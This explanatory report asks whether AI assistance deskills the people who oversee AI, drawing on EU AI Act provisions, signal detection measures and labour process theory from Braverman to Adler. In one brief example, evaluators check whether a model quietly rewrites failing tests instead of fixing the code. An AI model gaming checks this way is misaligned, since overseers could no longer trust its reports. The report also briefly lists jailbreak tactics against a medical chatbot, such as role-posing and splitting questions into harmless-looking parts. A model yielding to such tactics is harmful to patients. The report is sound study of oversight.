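# Does AI assistance deskill the people who oversee AI?

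## What overseers of AI do, and what losing skill would mean

Human overseers of AI watch what a system does, judge whether that is acceptable, and stop or correct the system when it isn't. Some oversee a system in daily use, like the radiologist who checks what a scan-reading program has marked. Others work for the companies that build AI models, or for outside institutes, and evaluate models before their public release. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, stress that oversight is deliberate, and that someone must hold the role, be trained for it, and be able to intervene as well as watch.

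AI systems now produce far more text, code and decisions than people can review, so overseers increasingly use AI to help them. The question is whether this help weakens the judgment their work depends on or moves it elsewhere. The first possibility is usually called "deskilling", but that word can mean a fall in the skill a job requires or a fall in the skill a person has, and the two are easy to confuse.

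### Four kinds of overseer

An evaluator measures what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model told to fix a failing program will fix the program or quietly rewrite the test that it fails. The evaluator builds a few hundred such tasks, runs the model on them, reads the transcripts (the records of everything the model wrote and did) and decides which ones show cheating. Identifying cheating is hard because a test can be wrong and a model can have a good reason to change it. AI can help at nearly every step, including by drafting tasks, summarising transcripts and grading them against a written standard. The evaluator may then read only a sample of the transcripts and the unusual cases.

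A red-teamer plays the attacker. To get a medical chatbot to give a dangerous dose, they might pose as a nurse, then switch languages, then split the question into parts that each look harmless. Much of the skill is guessing where the defences are weak and recognising that a partial success is worth following up. AI generates hundreds of attacks, tries them and sorts the replies, leaving the person to choose which directions to pursue.

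Raters score or compare a model's answers, and the developer often uses the results to train the model. For example, a rater might see two answers to a question about a tenancy dispute, where the more fluent answer gets the notice period wrong. An AI assistant can point out possible flaws in both answers before the rater decides, or give a first score for the rater to confirm.

A code reviewer reads a proposed change to a program before it is added. The change may run without errors and pass every test but still let one customer see another's invoices. When an AI wrote the change, the reviewer is overseeing AI, whatever their job title. AI also helps with the review by writing tests, explaining the change and commenting on suspicious lines before the reviewer has looked at them.

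These kinds of help differ in what they leave for the person to do. A summary replaces reading, so an evaluator who relies on it sees less of the raw record. With a proposed criticism, the rater still has all the material and also has a claim to check, but nothing requires them to look for other faults. Any argument about lost practice has to start by identifying which steps people have stopped doing.

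### Domain experts and people trained to spot AI failures

Overseers also differ in what they know. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes domain experts, who know a subject well enough to judge an output, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. A code reviewer is normally a domain expert, and so is a lawyer who rates legal answers. A rater who knows no law but has learned that models sometimes invent court cases has only knowledge of AI failures. Red-teamers mostly have this kind of knowledge too, while evaluators often need both kinds.

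A domain expert learned to judge code by writing it, which the AI now does instead. An oversight expert learned by seeing many failures, and that learning stops only if something, such as a summary, hides the failures. An organisation could therefore lose domain expertise while gaining oversight expertise.

Workshops run by Faas and colleagues illustrate how overseeing an AI changes a person's role. Four groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as working out where the AI was strong or weak, or concentrating on borderline cases. The researchers wanted to design better screens and did not set out to track participants' grading ability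 over time. But with so little time per answer, it is easy to see why overseers would shift from grading to learning the AI's strengths and weaknesses.

### What European law requires

The clearest public rule on the competence of overseers is in the European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law that puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or border control. Two of its articles matter here. The current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* gives as of 27 July 2026, obliges providers (the companies that put a system on the market) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The system must reach its user in a form that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation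 bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong and to miss what the machine fails to flag. (The Act's own wording is narrower: "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.)

The second duty falls on deployers, the organisations that use the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. It leaves deployers free to organise their own resources to do this.

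Neither article specifies how overseers are to stay competent. One could read "necessary competence" as a continuing duty, so that an overseer who has lost it no longer qualifies, but the articles set no test, no interval for retesting and no minimum of practice without the system. A deployer could appoint an excellent radiologist in the first year and never reassess their skill. The 2025 paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Context would include things that only the deployer controls, such as how many cases an overseer must clear per hour.

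None of this binds anyone yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. An amending law of July 2026 pushed both dates back. It did not change the two articles, which have the same wording in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. But it loosened the one general duty about what staff know. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they only have to take measures to support that literacy.

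Article 14 covers systems in use, so it mostly doesn't apply to evaluators and red-teamers who test models before release. Their competence is largely up to the organisations that employ them.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, argues that better AI weakens oversight because people stay competent only through practice, and AI now does the work that gave them that practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". The article gives little evidence about overseers themselves. It cites benchmark scores and flight simulators, and uses a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts. It concludes that in many cases the human in the loop could no longer do the job without the AI, but it doesn't estimate how many.

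### Skill in a job and skill in a person

In *Skill* (1990), the sociologist Spenner reviewed how social scientists had defined and measured skill and found an emerging consensus on two dimensions. One is substantive complexity, which the National Academies' *The Changing Nature of Work* (1999) describes as the degree of cognitive activity and analysis a job requires. The other is autonomy, also called autonomy-control, which is how much discretion workers have over how they do the job.

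An evaluator's work involves both complexity and autonomy. Judging whether a strange transcript amounts to cheating is complex, and evaluators exercise autonomy when they choose what to test next or decide that a result is too shaky to publish. An AI grader with a fixed standard could reduce both if the evaluator only has to confirm scores. AI could also make the work more complex while reducing autonomy. For example, if an AI tool clears the easy code changes and passes on only the hard ones, the reviewer's work gets more complex, but the tool selects which changes the reviewer sees.

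How closely the two dimensions are related is an empirical question. *Deskilling*, a study of eight waves of the Australian household survey HILDA, adds a third dimension called skill-intensity. Skill-intensity and autonomy followed broadly parallel trends overall but differed greatly in some industries and occupations. In *What is Skill?*, the economist Green (2011) treats autonomy as a complement to complexity and warns against merging them, because even work under tight rules can be complex.

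Green also makes the distinction that matters most for oversight, between skill and "job skill." Green defines skill as a personal quality that produces something of value and that training can increase, and job skill as what a job requires. The two can differ for long periods. A senior engineer who spends the day approving an AI's comments has more skill than the job requires. This wastes the engineer's skill and may be the start of its decline, but the engineer can still step in when something goes wrong. The mismatch is dangerous for oversight when the job requires someone who could overrule the AI and the person doing it can't.

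Appearances are a poor guide to both the skill a job requires and the skill a person has. Green notes that pay and titles can drift away from what a job involves, so a firm may go on calling people evaluators long after their work has changed. Experts may also misjudge their own skill. Green cites the sociologist Paul Attewell's point that very complex tasks can become second nature and feel easy, and a person may not miss an ability they never noticed using. Averages can mislead too, because they also depend on how many people do each job. *Deciphering Prometheus* (Spenner, 1983) separates changes in the content of jobs from changes in the mix of jobs. If a laboratory keeps its ten evaluators in the same jobs and hires fifty people to confirm AI grades, the average skill of its oversight jobs falls, though no job has become simpler and nobody has lost any skill.

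### Four changes that look alike from outside

Imagine a team that reads transcripts of an AI customer-service agent and flags those in which the agent did something wrong. At first the team catches 80 of every 100 bad transcripts. Then it gets a tool that summarises each transcript. Two years later the team catches 60 of every 100. At least four things could explain the drop.

The reviewers may have lost skill. They used to notice when the agent promised a refund it had no power to give, but after two years of reading summaries they no longer do, even with the whole transcript and plenty of time. Skill loss here means a decline in an ability that a person once had, so establishing it requires knowing how good the person used to be.

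A team can also lose skill through turnover, even if no individual gets worse. Suppose half the veterans leave, still as skilled as ever, and their replacements learn the job from summaries. The replacements never read the few thousand raw transcripts that taught the veterans to recognise trouble. This is missed formation, and a refresher course can't fix it because the replacements never learned the skill in the first place. An organisation with low turnover might not notice a problem for years.

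A third possibility is that everyone could have found the errors but didn't look hard enough. Gaube and colleagues point out that oversight often means long stretches of passive monitoring, which people are bad at, and that productivity targets can reward people for accepting the AI's output quickly. Automation bias can have the same effect, as when a reviewer finds no problem because the AI's summary mentions none. Faas and colleagues list four things an effective overseer needs, taken from earlier work: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (which exhaustion can weaken, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. Only the knowledge is a skill in the ordinary sense. A tired or hurried reviewer still has it and can use it when rested or given more time.

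Finally, there may have been a relocation of judgment, in which it moves to other people, to other stages of the work or into the design of tools, and the organisation still has it. For example, an engineer might study two years of refund errors and write a check that stops most of them before any transcript reaches the reviewers. The remaining errors are harder to catch, so the reviewers catch a smaller share of them, but fewer errors reach customers than before. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight with similar layers. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects a single report, a designer watches for a slow decline in the system across many patients and retrains it, and a compliance officer can use patients' reports to demand retraining. A test of only the radiologist would miss most of the judgment in that arrangement.

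The idea of relocation has a limit, which matters a good deal when the tool is an AI. If a person worked out what a bad refund looks like and built that into a check, the organisation has kept the judgment and can inspect it. But if the team came to accept whatever a model flags, and nobody can tell when the model is wrong, it is hard to call this relocation. The org chart would look the same, but the team has lost the judgment and the organisation no longer holds it in a form it controls.

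Skill loss and relocation are rival explanations of the fall from 80 to 60. If skill loss alone explains it, reviewers working without the tool do worse than they used to on the same material, and nobody else in the organisation makes up the difference. If the cause is relocation alone, the organisation as a whole catches at least as much as before, and the person or check now doing that work can be identified.

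Both can be partly true, and one can lead to the other. Once the engineer's check has taken over refund errors, the reviewers stop practising on them and may well get worse at catching them, which does no harm until the check fails. Evidence about individuals therefore answers only half the question. For example, researchers reported that doctors found fewer precancerous growths in unaided colonoscopies after their clinics had introduced AI, but this did not show what the clinics as a whole could still catch.

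### Sensitivity and criterion

Even the fall from 80 to 60 needs careful interpretation, because the share of errors people catch depends on both how well they can detect errors and how readily they raise an alarm. A reviewer who flags everything catches every error. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers gather evidence until they have enough to act on. The standard mathematics for such tasks separates the ability to detect errors from the readiness to flag them.

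It needs two rates. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags by mistake. The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve: z(50%) is 0, higher rates give positive values and lower rates give negative ones. Then

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

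The first quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), measures sensitivity, which is how well a person tells faulty work from sound work, regardless of how readily they raise an alarm. The second, c, is the criterion, or how much evidence the person wants before calling something an error. A reviewer with a higher c is more reluctant to flag errors. Both formulas make the simplifying assumption, which is sometimes wrong, that the reviewer's impressions of faulty and sound items follow bell curves of equal width.

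Suppose the team began with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The z values are 0.84 and −1.28, so d′ is 2.12 and c is 0.22. Two years later its hit rate is 60%, and there are two cases for its false-alarm rate.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Later, if false alarms fell too | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| Later, if false alarms stayed put | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |

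In the middle row, the reviewers can tell faulty transcripts from sound ones just as well as before, but they have become more reluctant to flag a transcript. Out of 100 faulty and 1,000 sound transcripts, they used to flag 180, of which 80 were faulty. Now they flag 90, of which 60 are faulty. A manager who looked only at the flags would think the team had become more accurate, because two-thirds of its flags are now correct, compared with fewer than half before. But the team now misses 40 faulty transcripts, up from 20.

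A criterion can rise for ordinary reasons. Colleagues may have complained about false alarms, or the agent may have improved, so that errors are rarer and each suspicion is less likely to be right. Automation bias can also raise it, if a clean summary makes a reviewer want stronger evidence before disagreeing. An organisation might be able to lower a high criterion simply by telling reviewers that it would like more false alarms. That would not help the team in the bottom row, which has become worse at telling the two kinds of transcript apart.

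Skill loss would lower d′, but so would an intake of newcomers who had never learned the skill, an engineer's check that left only the difficult cases, or a team that was tired when tested. We therefore cannot tell from d′ alone why performance has become worse.

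## Braverman's deskilling thesis and its rivals

The modern argument about deskilling began with Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), a book about factories and offices. Braverman argued that new technology demanded less and less skill from most workers, because employers had spent a century taking the knowledge out of their jobs. Most writers on industry at the time held that it demanded ever more. The book revived labour process theory, the study of how employers organise work and how this changes workers' skill and control.

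Braverman's deskilling thesis bears on AI oversight because he also had a view about where workers' knowledge goes. In his account, it moves from the shop floor to managers in an office, so the organisation keeps the judgment that the jobs lose.

### How employers take over a craft

Braverman's argument starts with the fact that an employer who hires a worker for a day buys the capacity to work, not a set amount of work. The employer is less sure what this will yield than a buyer of coal would be, because how much work gets done depends on the worker's mood, habits and interests. Early industrialists tried to avoid this problem by buying finished goods from people who worked at home. Braverman lists the troubles that followed: irregular output, stolen material, uneven quality and, above all, the employer's inability to change how people did the work. Gathering workers under one roof for a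 wage removed that last obstacle, but it made the employer responsible for getting the work out of them. The same problem is acute in AI oversight, because it is hard to tell by watching whether someone has spent an hour reading transcripts carefully or skimming them.

An employer can't direct work that only the workers understand, so the next step is to collect what they know. Braverman's main source on this is Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management". A machinist cutting metal on a lathe had to take a dozen variables into account, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut. In 1880 Taylor began experiments on these variables that lasted 26 years and used more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. He turned the results into a special slide rule that gave the best settings, and machinists then had to follow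 instructions based on it. Taylor thought bricklayers had probably discovered all of his colleague Frank Gilbreth's improved methods many times in 4,000 years, but he wanted management to have the knowledge because workers tended to keep such discoveries to themselves.

Once managers have the workers' knowledge, they can do the thinking. Taylor wrote that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop" and given to a planning department. Braverman calls this the separation of conception from execution. He prefers that phrase to "mental and manual labour" because employers can also divide office work between people who decide and people who carry out the decisions. The planning department also took over checking and inspection, so reviewing other people's work began as part of conception.

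Dividing the work also makes it cheaper, as the mathematician Charles Babbage explained in 1832. If one person does a whole job, the employer must pay for someone who can do its hardest part, even while that person does the easy parts. If the employer splits the job, each part can go to the cheapest person able to do it. Braverman calls this the Babbage principle and illustrates it with an early meatpacking line that had more than thirty specialties and twenty rates of pay, from 16 to 50 cents an hour. The 50-cent men did only the most delicate work on the hide and the splitting of the backbone.

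The same arithmetic applies to evaluation. Suppose eight hours of evaluating a model include two hours of hard cases and six hours of sorting easy ones. An evaluator costs $100 an hour, and a person who can only sort costs $25. If the evaluator does everything, the day's work costs $800. If the company gives the sorting to the lower-paid person, the cost falls to $350 (2 × $100 + 6 × $25), although nobody works any faster. An AI that sorts for almost nothing brings the cost close to $200.

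Machines then entrench the division of labor. Braverman had worked in steel layout, where workers read blueprints and marked steel plates to show others where to cut, drill or bend them. Shops with enough work first gave the simplest marking to lower-paid "markers". In the 1950s some began to project the drawing straight onto the steel, which left the layout worker little to do but focus the projector and trace. Finally a control tape guided the cutting torch, and the remaining layout work moved to the office. Braverman insists that the technology required none of this. Skilled machinists, for instance, could have programmed the new tape-controlled machine tools themselves, but employers preferred to divide the work so that they could hire lower-paid people.

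Braverman did not think everyone would lose, because the Babbage principle also frees a small group of experts from simple work. It therefore divides work into a few very valuable jobs and many cheap ones.

### Other ways to control skilled workers

Critics in the late 1970s and 1980s accepted that employers need control but doubted that they always get it by removing skill from jobs. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) summarises three of these replies for researchers who study how people use computers.

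Andrew Friedman distinguished two strategies that managers use to control workers. Under direct control, they supervise workers closely and leave them little discretion. Under "responsible autonomy", they give workers leeway and try to win their loyalty to the firm's goals. Friedman thought that Marx and Braverman had concentrated on direct control, and that managers increasingly relied on responsible autonomy because workers resisted coercion and coercion had limits. The distinction matters for red-teaming because a manager can hardly write instructions for finding an attack that nobody has thought of.

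In *Contested Terrain*, Richard Edwards distinguished three kinds of workplace control by their source. Simple control comes from a boss who threatens, favours and fires people. Technical control comes from the design and pace of the machinery, as on an assembly line. Bureaucratic control comes from written rules, job grades and career ladders. An AI review tool can combine technical and bureaucratic control, because the queue sets the reviewer's pace and a scoring guide defines what counts as a fault.

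Michael Burawoy asked why workers cooperate. In the machine shop described in *Manufacturing Consent*, workers on piece rates treated their quotas as a game, which they called "making out". They enjoyed beating the quota and outdoing their neighbours, so nobody had to force them to keep up. A review team that compares how many transcripts each member clears per hour could easily start playing the same game. Its members would choose not to read transcripts carefully, even though they still knew how.

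The later contingency view gave up the general prediction of deskilling. Adler (2004), in *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production*, quotes Chris Smith and Paul Thompson, who wrote in 1999 that labour process theory "is not dependent on deskilling or Taylorism". They kept only the claim that competition forces firms to continually change how people work, and that employers and workers then fight over the changes. Skill may rise or fall, depending on who wins. This view fits mixed evidence easily but offers little help in predicting which will happen. Adler instead objects that if skill has risen across whole economies for a century, the cause is more likely to be industry's own need for skilled people than workers' victories in particular disputes.

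### Adler's case that capitalism raises skill

Adler's alternative comes from a disputed passage in *Capital*, where Marx wrote that modern industry must replace the worker crippled by a single repeated task with a "fully developed individual" who can do many kinds of work. Braverman took this to mean that industry needs such people but capitalism will not produce them. Adler (1990), in *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, suggests that Marx may have expected capitalism itself to move in that direction. Firms keep changing their methods, so they need people who can adapt, which creates pressure for more education. On this reading, deskilling hurts the workers it affects, but it is local and short-lived within a long rise in skill.

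In the 2004 chapter, Adler goes on to divide skill into mastery of complex tasks and mastery of the relations that coordinate one task with another. Many researchers judge those relations by how much autonomy a worker has, much as Spenner treated autonomy as one of skill's two dimensions. Adler calls that "precisely the wrong yardstick", because it measures what the independent craftsman lost but misses how people now depend on one another's knowledge, a dependence that can be coercive or collaborative.

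Taylor's planning department took discretion away from machinists and created some very repetitive jobs, as Adler admits. But it also turned private tricks of the trade into shared knowledge that workers could cite in their own negotiations, and it opened up new technical occupations. In *The forces of production, lean production and management*, Vidal draws on a study of 31 American manufacturing firms and likewise separates the development of productive methods from the relations of ownership and control around them.

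An evaluator who has to use the company's shared list of cheating patterns gives up some discretion. But they benefit from the experience of everyone who contributed to the list, and can probably recognise tricks they would never have met alone. That could well be a gain in skill by Adler's standard.

Still, a definition without autonomy fits oversight awkwardly. An overseer who isn't free to disagree with the AI can't do the job at all, whereas a baker who must follow the company recipe can still bake good bread. Adler also calls the chapter's form of argument "assertion rather than demonstration", so its optimism rests on the historical record of skill, which the next section covers.

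### What each theory implies for a team of evaluators

None of these theories was developed for AI oversight, so we have to infer what they predict about it. A hypothetical company has ten evaluators who design tests, read transcripts and decide which show a model cheating. It then buys an AI grader.

| Theory | Who keeps the judgment | Who is paid less | Which tasks split off |
|---|---|---|---|
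| Braverman | A few senior people who set the grading standard | Most evaluators, or the cheaper staff who replace them | Reading, sorting and first verdicts |
| Friedman | Evaluators whose work managers can't specify in advance | Staff on routine work under close supervision | Grading of familiar failures |
| Edwards | Whoever writes the rules and sets up the queue | People in the lower job grades | Choosing what to review and in what order |
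| Burawoy | Evaluators, who may trade care for output | Those who miss their targets | None in particular; careful reading shrinks |
| Smith and Thompson | Whichever side has more bargaining power | Groups that are easy to replace | Whatever the weaker side fails to defend |
| Adler | Evaluators and specialists who share standards and tools | Some people whose specialty disappears | Routine grading, while the remaining jobs broaden |

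Braverman and Adler would both expect the AI to take over routine grading, so that alone doesn't favour either of them. They disagree about what the evaluators do next. The evidence favours Braverman if the company replaces them with people it can train in a week and lets only two managers change the grading standard. It favours Adler if the evaluators move on to harder cases, need longer training and help to revise the standard. Friedman would not be surprised to find both patterns in one company, with autonomy for the red-teamers and close supervision for the raters.

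Unlike the others, Burawoy's account does not require any change to the organisation chart. The same evaluators could keep their authority and pay but use less of that authority. Someone studying job descriptions would miss this.

### When reviewing turns into execution

AI seems at first to reverse what Taylor did. A programmer who used to write code now tells an AI what the code should do and judges the result, keeping the work of conception and leaving execution to the AI. If all oversight worked like this, Braverman's thesis would apply to the AI rather than the overseer.

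But reviewing involves choosing what to examine, deciding what counts as a fault, looking for evidence and reaching a verdict. Suppose the AI selects 50 transcripts out of 10,000, applies a standard that the reviewer didn't write, highlights three sentences and drafts the verdict, and the reviewer clicks "agree". Most of the judging then happens before the reviewer sees the transcripts, even though the job title still suggests that the reviewer does it.

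Braverman found something similar in the offices of the early 1970s, where some firms, especially in Germany, gave executives and lawyers books of numbered, ready-made clauses. Instead of dictating a letter, they picked the numbers of the clauses they wanted, and a typist assembled them. He also scorned employers who offered workers "the illusion of making decisions by choosing among fixed and limited alternatives".

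A reviewer who can pull transcripts that the AI passed over, reopen a case it cleared or get the standard changed is still doing what Braverman called conception, even if they accept most of the AI's drafts. An "agree" button therefore doesn't prove that the job has been deskilled. That depends on whether reviewers have the time and authority to take these steps, and whether they ever do.

Taylor's planning department had gathered, tested and understood the knowledge built into his slide rule. A company can also train a grading model on its evaluators' past verdicts, which collects their knowledge much as Taylor collected the machinists'. A further and more troubling difference is that the company's managers don't receive a set of rules they can read. Braverman assumed that management gained the knowledge workers lost. His theory doesn't account for the possibility that, once the evaluators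 leave, neither group will have it.

### Jobs, persons and the employer's motive

Braverman's thesis is mainly about why a company might redesign a job, such as an evaluator's, so that it needs less skill. It is much less about whether the person in the job becomes less skilled. A machinist whose job is reduced to pushing buttons does not immediately lose the ability to cut metal.

Where Braverman does describe workforces changing, they change largely through recruitment. New industrial workers often came from farms, had never known the craft, and accepted the divided work as they found it. Over several generations, people came to call a few weeks' training a "skill". In this report's terms, that is closer to missed formation than to skill loss. The same could happen at an AI company in a few years if most of its reviewers joined after it began using an AI grader.

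The claim that a person's own ability declines is much older. Adam Smith made it in 1776, in a passage quoted in the introduction to the 1998 edition of Braverman's book. Smith wrote that someone who spends a lifetime on a few simple operations has no occasion to use their understanding and so loses "the habit of such exertion". He was describing a whole working life. We can't use a theory of management to determine whether two years of reading AI summaries could do the same to an experienced reviewer, because that depends on how learning and memory work.

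Braverman's account of employers' motives may not apply to AI oversight either. Companies may give evaluators AI simply because there are too many transcripts to read. Braverman would not have seen this as a separate explanation, since he thought employers sought control, cheap labour and higher output together. In *A Labour Process to Nowhere*, Cohen argues that the debate after Braverman focused too much on control, when the central issue is exploitation and the production of value. On that view, employers have no particular wish to take decisions away from workers, but will do so when it is profitable.

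A company that wants only speed should treat disagreement with the AI differently from one that wants control. If speed is the goal, the company has little reason to stop an evaluator from ignoring the AI when that is the quicker way to the right answer. A company that wants control may require written reasons for every override, even if the paperwork slows the work. It may also keep evaluators away from the grading standard, though they know best where it fails.

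Another possible motive for dividing work is to save scarce experts for the tasks only they can do. Employers often give this reason. Braverman thought it "on the whole false", but he allowed that it could be true in wartime or during rapid expansion. AI development is expanding rapidly, so a laboratory that says it can't find enough good evaluators may well be telling the truth. That would make the division of work more defensible, but evaluators who read no raw transcripts would still get no practice at reading them.

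### Recent uses of the theory for AI

Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI*, published fifty years after Braverman's book, treats AI as a more advanced stage of the automation he described. Employers first break work into small pieces, which machines can then take over. The essay points out that Babbage both analysed the division of labour and designed early calculating machines. It emphasises Marx's idea of the "collective worker", meaning everyone involved in production taken together, along with the knowledge built into their machines. This idea is useful for studying oversight because it directs attention to what reviewers, managers and tools can catch together.

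The essay argues from history and theory about labour in general. Evaluators and red-teamers are unusual workers because they produce judgments about a machine, and a wrong judgment may not come to light for months. The history in the essay also gives a reason for caution about forecasts. Many people in the 1950s feared that automation would cause mass unemployment, and the essay concedes that most of those fears were exaggerated at the time.

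Qin and Cheon apply the theory to the design of workplace software. They argue that researchers in their field have studied coordination between colleagues much more closely than relations between workers and employers. They suggest that designers could build systems that reunite conception and execution. In a tool for reviewing AI output, that might mean letting reviewers draw their own samples and propose changes to the scoring guide. Qin and Cheon also want researchers to study managers, not just workers. That is good advice for studying oversight, because watching a reviewer work through a queue won't show who chose its contents or why.

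Their paper is a literature review and research agenda, and it does not measure anyone's skill. Someone could use it to ask why a company bought a review tool and who gained authority from it. They would have to test the reviewers to find out whether they can still catch errors without the tool.

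## How the deskilling thesis fared when it was tested

After Braverman's book, researchers tested whether new technology lowered the skill that jobs require. Their answers depended a good deal on how they studied the question. Spenner reviewed the research in 1983 and found that case studies of particular trades and plants reported sharp rises and sharp falls in skill, while studies of the whole workforce showed little net change in the preceding years.

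Case studies and workforce statistics could both be right, because rises and falls in skill in different places can cancel out. But case studies usually follow changes in the content of jobs, while workforce statistics mostly record changes in the mix of jobs.

Suppose a metal shop has 40 machinists, whose work scores 8 out of 10 for skill, and 60 machine operators, whose work scores 4. The average is 5.6. New machines then take over some of the machinists' planning, and their job falls to 7. The shop also does more complicated work than before, so it now employs 60 machinists and 40 operators. The average rises to 5.8. One can split the change into two parts:

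change in average skill = Σ (old share of workers × change in the job's skill) + Σ (change in share of workers × the job's new skill)

The change in content is 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4. The change in mix is (0.2 × 7) − (0.2 × 4) = +0.6. A case study of the machinists would correctly show deskilling, while a census would correctly show upgrading.

### Who programmed the machine tools

Metalworking became the main test case. On a conventional lathe or milling machine, a machinist reads a drawing, decides the order of the cuts and guides the tool by hand, whereas a program guides the tool on a numerically controlled machine. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the first such machine in the early 1950s. *Automation After the Assembly Line* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) reports that the Air Force wanted it for helicopter rotor parts that even skilled machinists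 struggled to cut accurately enough. In the large plants that first bought the machines, a specialist in an office usually wrote the programs.

The historian David Noble argued that managers moved programming to the office to break the machinists' control over their work. Machinists then had little left to do except load and unload the machine, watch it run, and carry out minor finishing and inspection.

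Scott (1987), in *Craft skills in flexible manufacturing systems*, thought that Noble and Braverman had overlooked more ordinary reasons for having programmers, rather than machine operators, write the programs. Aerospace firms used the early machines to make complicated parts in fairly small numbers. Programming these parts was slow and intricate on the computers of the time, and the machines already stood idle too often for managers to let operators write programs at them. Large aerospace plants could easily supply programmers. Smaller firms later copied the arrangement, even for simpler parts.

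In the 1970s, microprocessors made it possible to correct a program at the machine and, on some later models, to write one there. If slow computers had kept programming in the office, it should then have begun to move back to the shop floor, but if managers wanted control, they would have tried to keep it where it was. Scott studied fifteen British "flexible manufacturing systems", in which automatic transport links computer-controlled machine tools. The results give Noble some support, because managers still tended to restrict what operators could do with programs and working methods, even though the systems tended to perform better where operators had more discretion.

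But Noble and Braverman also expected the machines to make craft skill unnecessary, and Scott's evidence goes against that. Plants still needed traditional machining skills to get the systems working and to run them. Early control systems couldn't detect many of their own faults, and less skilled operators often couldn't either. One manager told Scott that running a computer-controlled lathe still involved noticing when "the noise it's making has changed". The nearest equivalent in AI oversight might be an evaluator who notices that a batch of AI-assigned grades looks wrong before any formal check has failed.

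Bryn Jones, who supervised Scott's thesis, had asked in a 1982 chapter whether numerical control destroyed engineering skills or redistributed them, relocating them from the lathe to the programming office. Drawing on Jones and others, Scott lists conditions that affected how much skill and control machinists retained, including machine design, the programmers' ability, batch size and the workforce's bargaining power. Frequent product changes helped machinists, for example, because each new program needed a trial run and somebody had to spot its mistakes.

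In 1986 Kelley compared case studies of automated machining from several countries and found no overriding pattern of deskilling and little evidence of a general rise in skill. Differences between the cases seemed to depend on the form of the technology, the system of industrial relations, how a plant had previously organised work, and whether it ran into unexpected technical or logistical problems. Some managers followed Taylor's approach, while others let workers participate and centred the design on either the technology or the workers.

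Kelley's comparison counts against Braverman's general prediction more than against his account of managers' motives, since some did behave as he described. It doesn't show how common each outcome was, because the plants weren't chosen at random.

The size of the employer may matter too. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in December 1984, B. Kuttner, president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, objected that Noble had generalised from aerospace. Kuttner agreed that aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting, but he saw the opposite of deskilling in small "job shops", which make short runs of many different parts. There, he had seen the new machines succeed only under an experienced machinist who also decided how to cut the part.

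Kuttner also claimed that job shops had about 90% of the numerically controlled machines in use. The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied that, according to a 1983 survey, 60% were in plants with more than a hundred employees. Kuttner was probably wrong about how typical small shops were, but he could still have been right about what happened in them. Fallows conceded that Kuttner's account might become more representative as small shops bought more of the machines. Similarly, a study of AI oversight at one large laboratory, where separate teams build the tools and do the grading, may be a poor guide to oversight at a five-person evaluation firm where everyone does both.

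### What machinists could work out for themselves

Most of this debate concerned jobs, but Martin and Beach (1992) came closer to testing people in *Technical and Symbolic Knowledge in CNC Machining*. (CNC stands for computer numerical control.) They gave practical problems to 45 people in the industry: 30 machinists, eight operators who ran machines that others had set up, and seven engineers. Ten of the machinists had never programmed a machine at work, nine had written between five and 25 programs, and eleven had written at least a hundred. Participants spent about two hours planning how to make an electrical connector from a blueprint, writing instructions for part of the job and diagnosing two faults.

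Programming seemed to change how machinists planned. When asked what they would consider before starting, the most experienced programmers often explained how one choice depended on another, such as how the metal determined the cutting tools. Such links made up 57% of the considerations they mentioned, compared with 28% for machinists who had never programmed. They also described the work more nearly in the order they would do it. However, that comparison used only five people from each group.

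The engineers' results show what can be lost when decisions about machining are made in an office. Five of the seven had never made a part on a machine. They wrote programs fluently but tended to leave out practical details, and when asked to plan the job they mostly explained general principles. Martin and Beach doubted that this counted as planning at all. The engineers also made more errors in the programming language than the experienced machinists, averaging 2.5 against 1.5. Nobody did very well under these artificial conditions, and an expert judged that only about a quarter to a third of the programs would run.

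The fault-finding problems are the most relevant to oversight. In one, a drill had broken, and in the other, a finished part had the wrong dimensions. Either fault could have come from the machine or the program. Martin and Beach concluded that how people explained the faults, and how readily they thought of alternatives, varied with their machining experience rather than their programming experience. An AI company might take this as a reason to keep evaluators who have read many raw transcripts, even after it has trained others to operate the grading tool.

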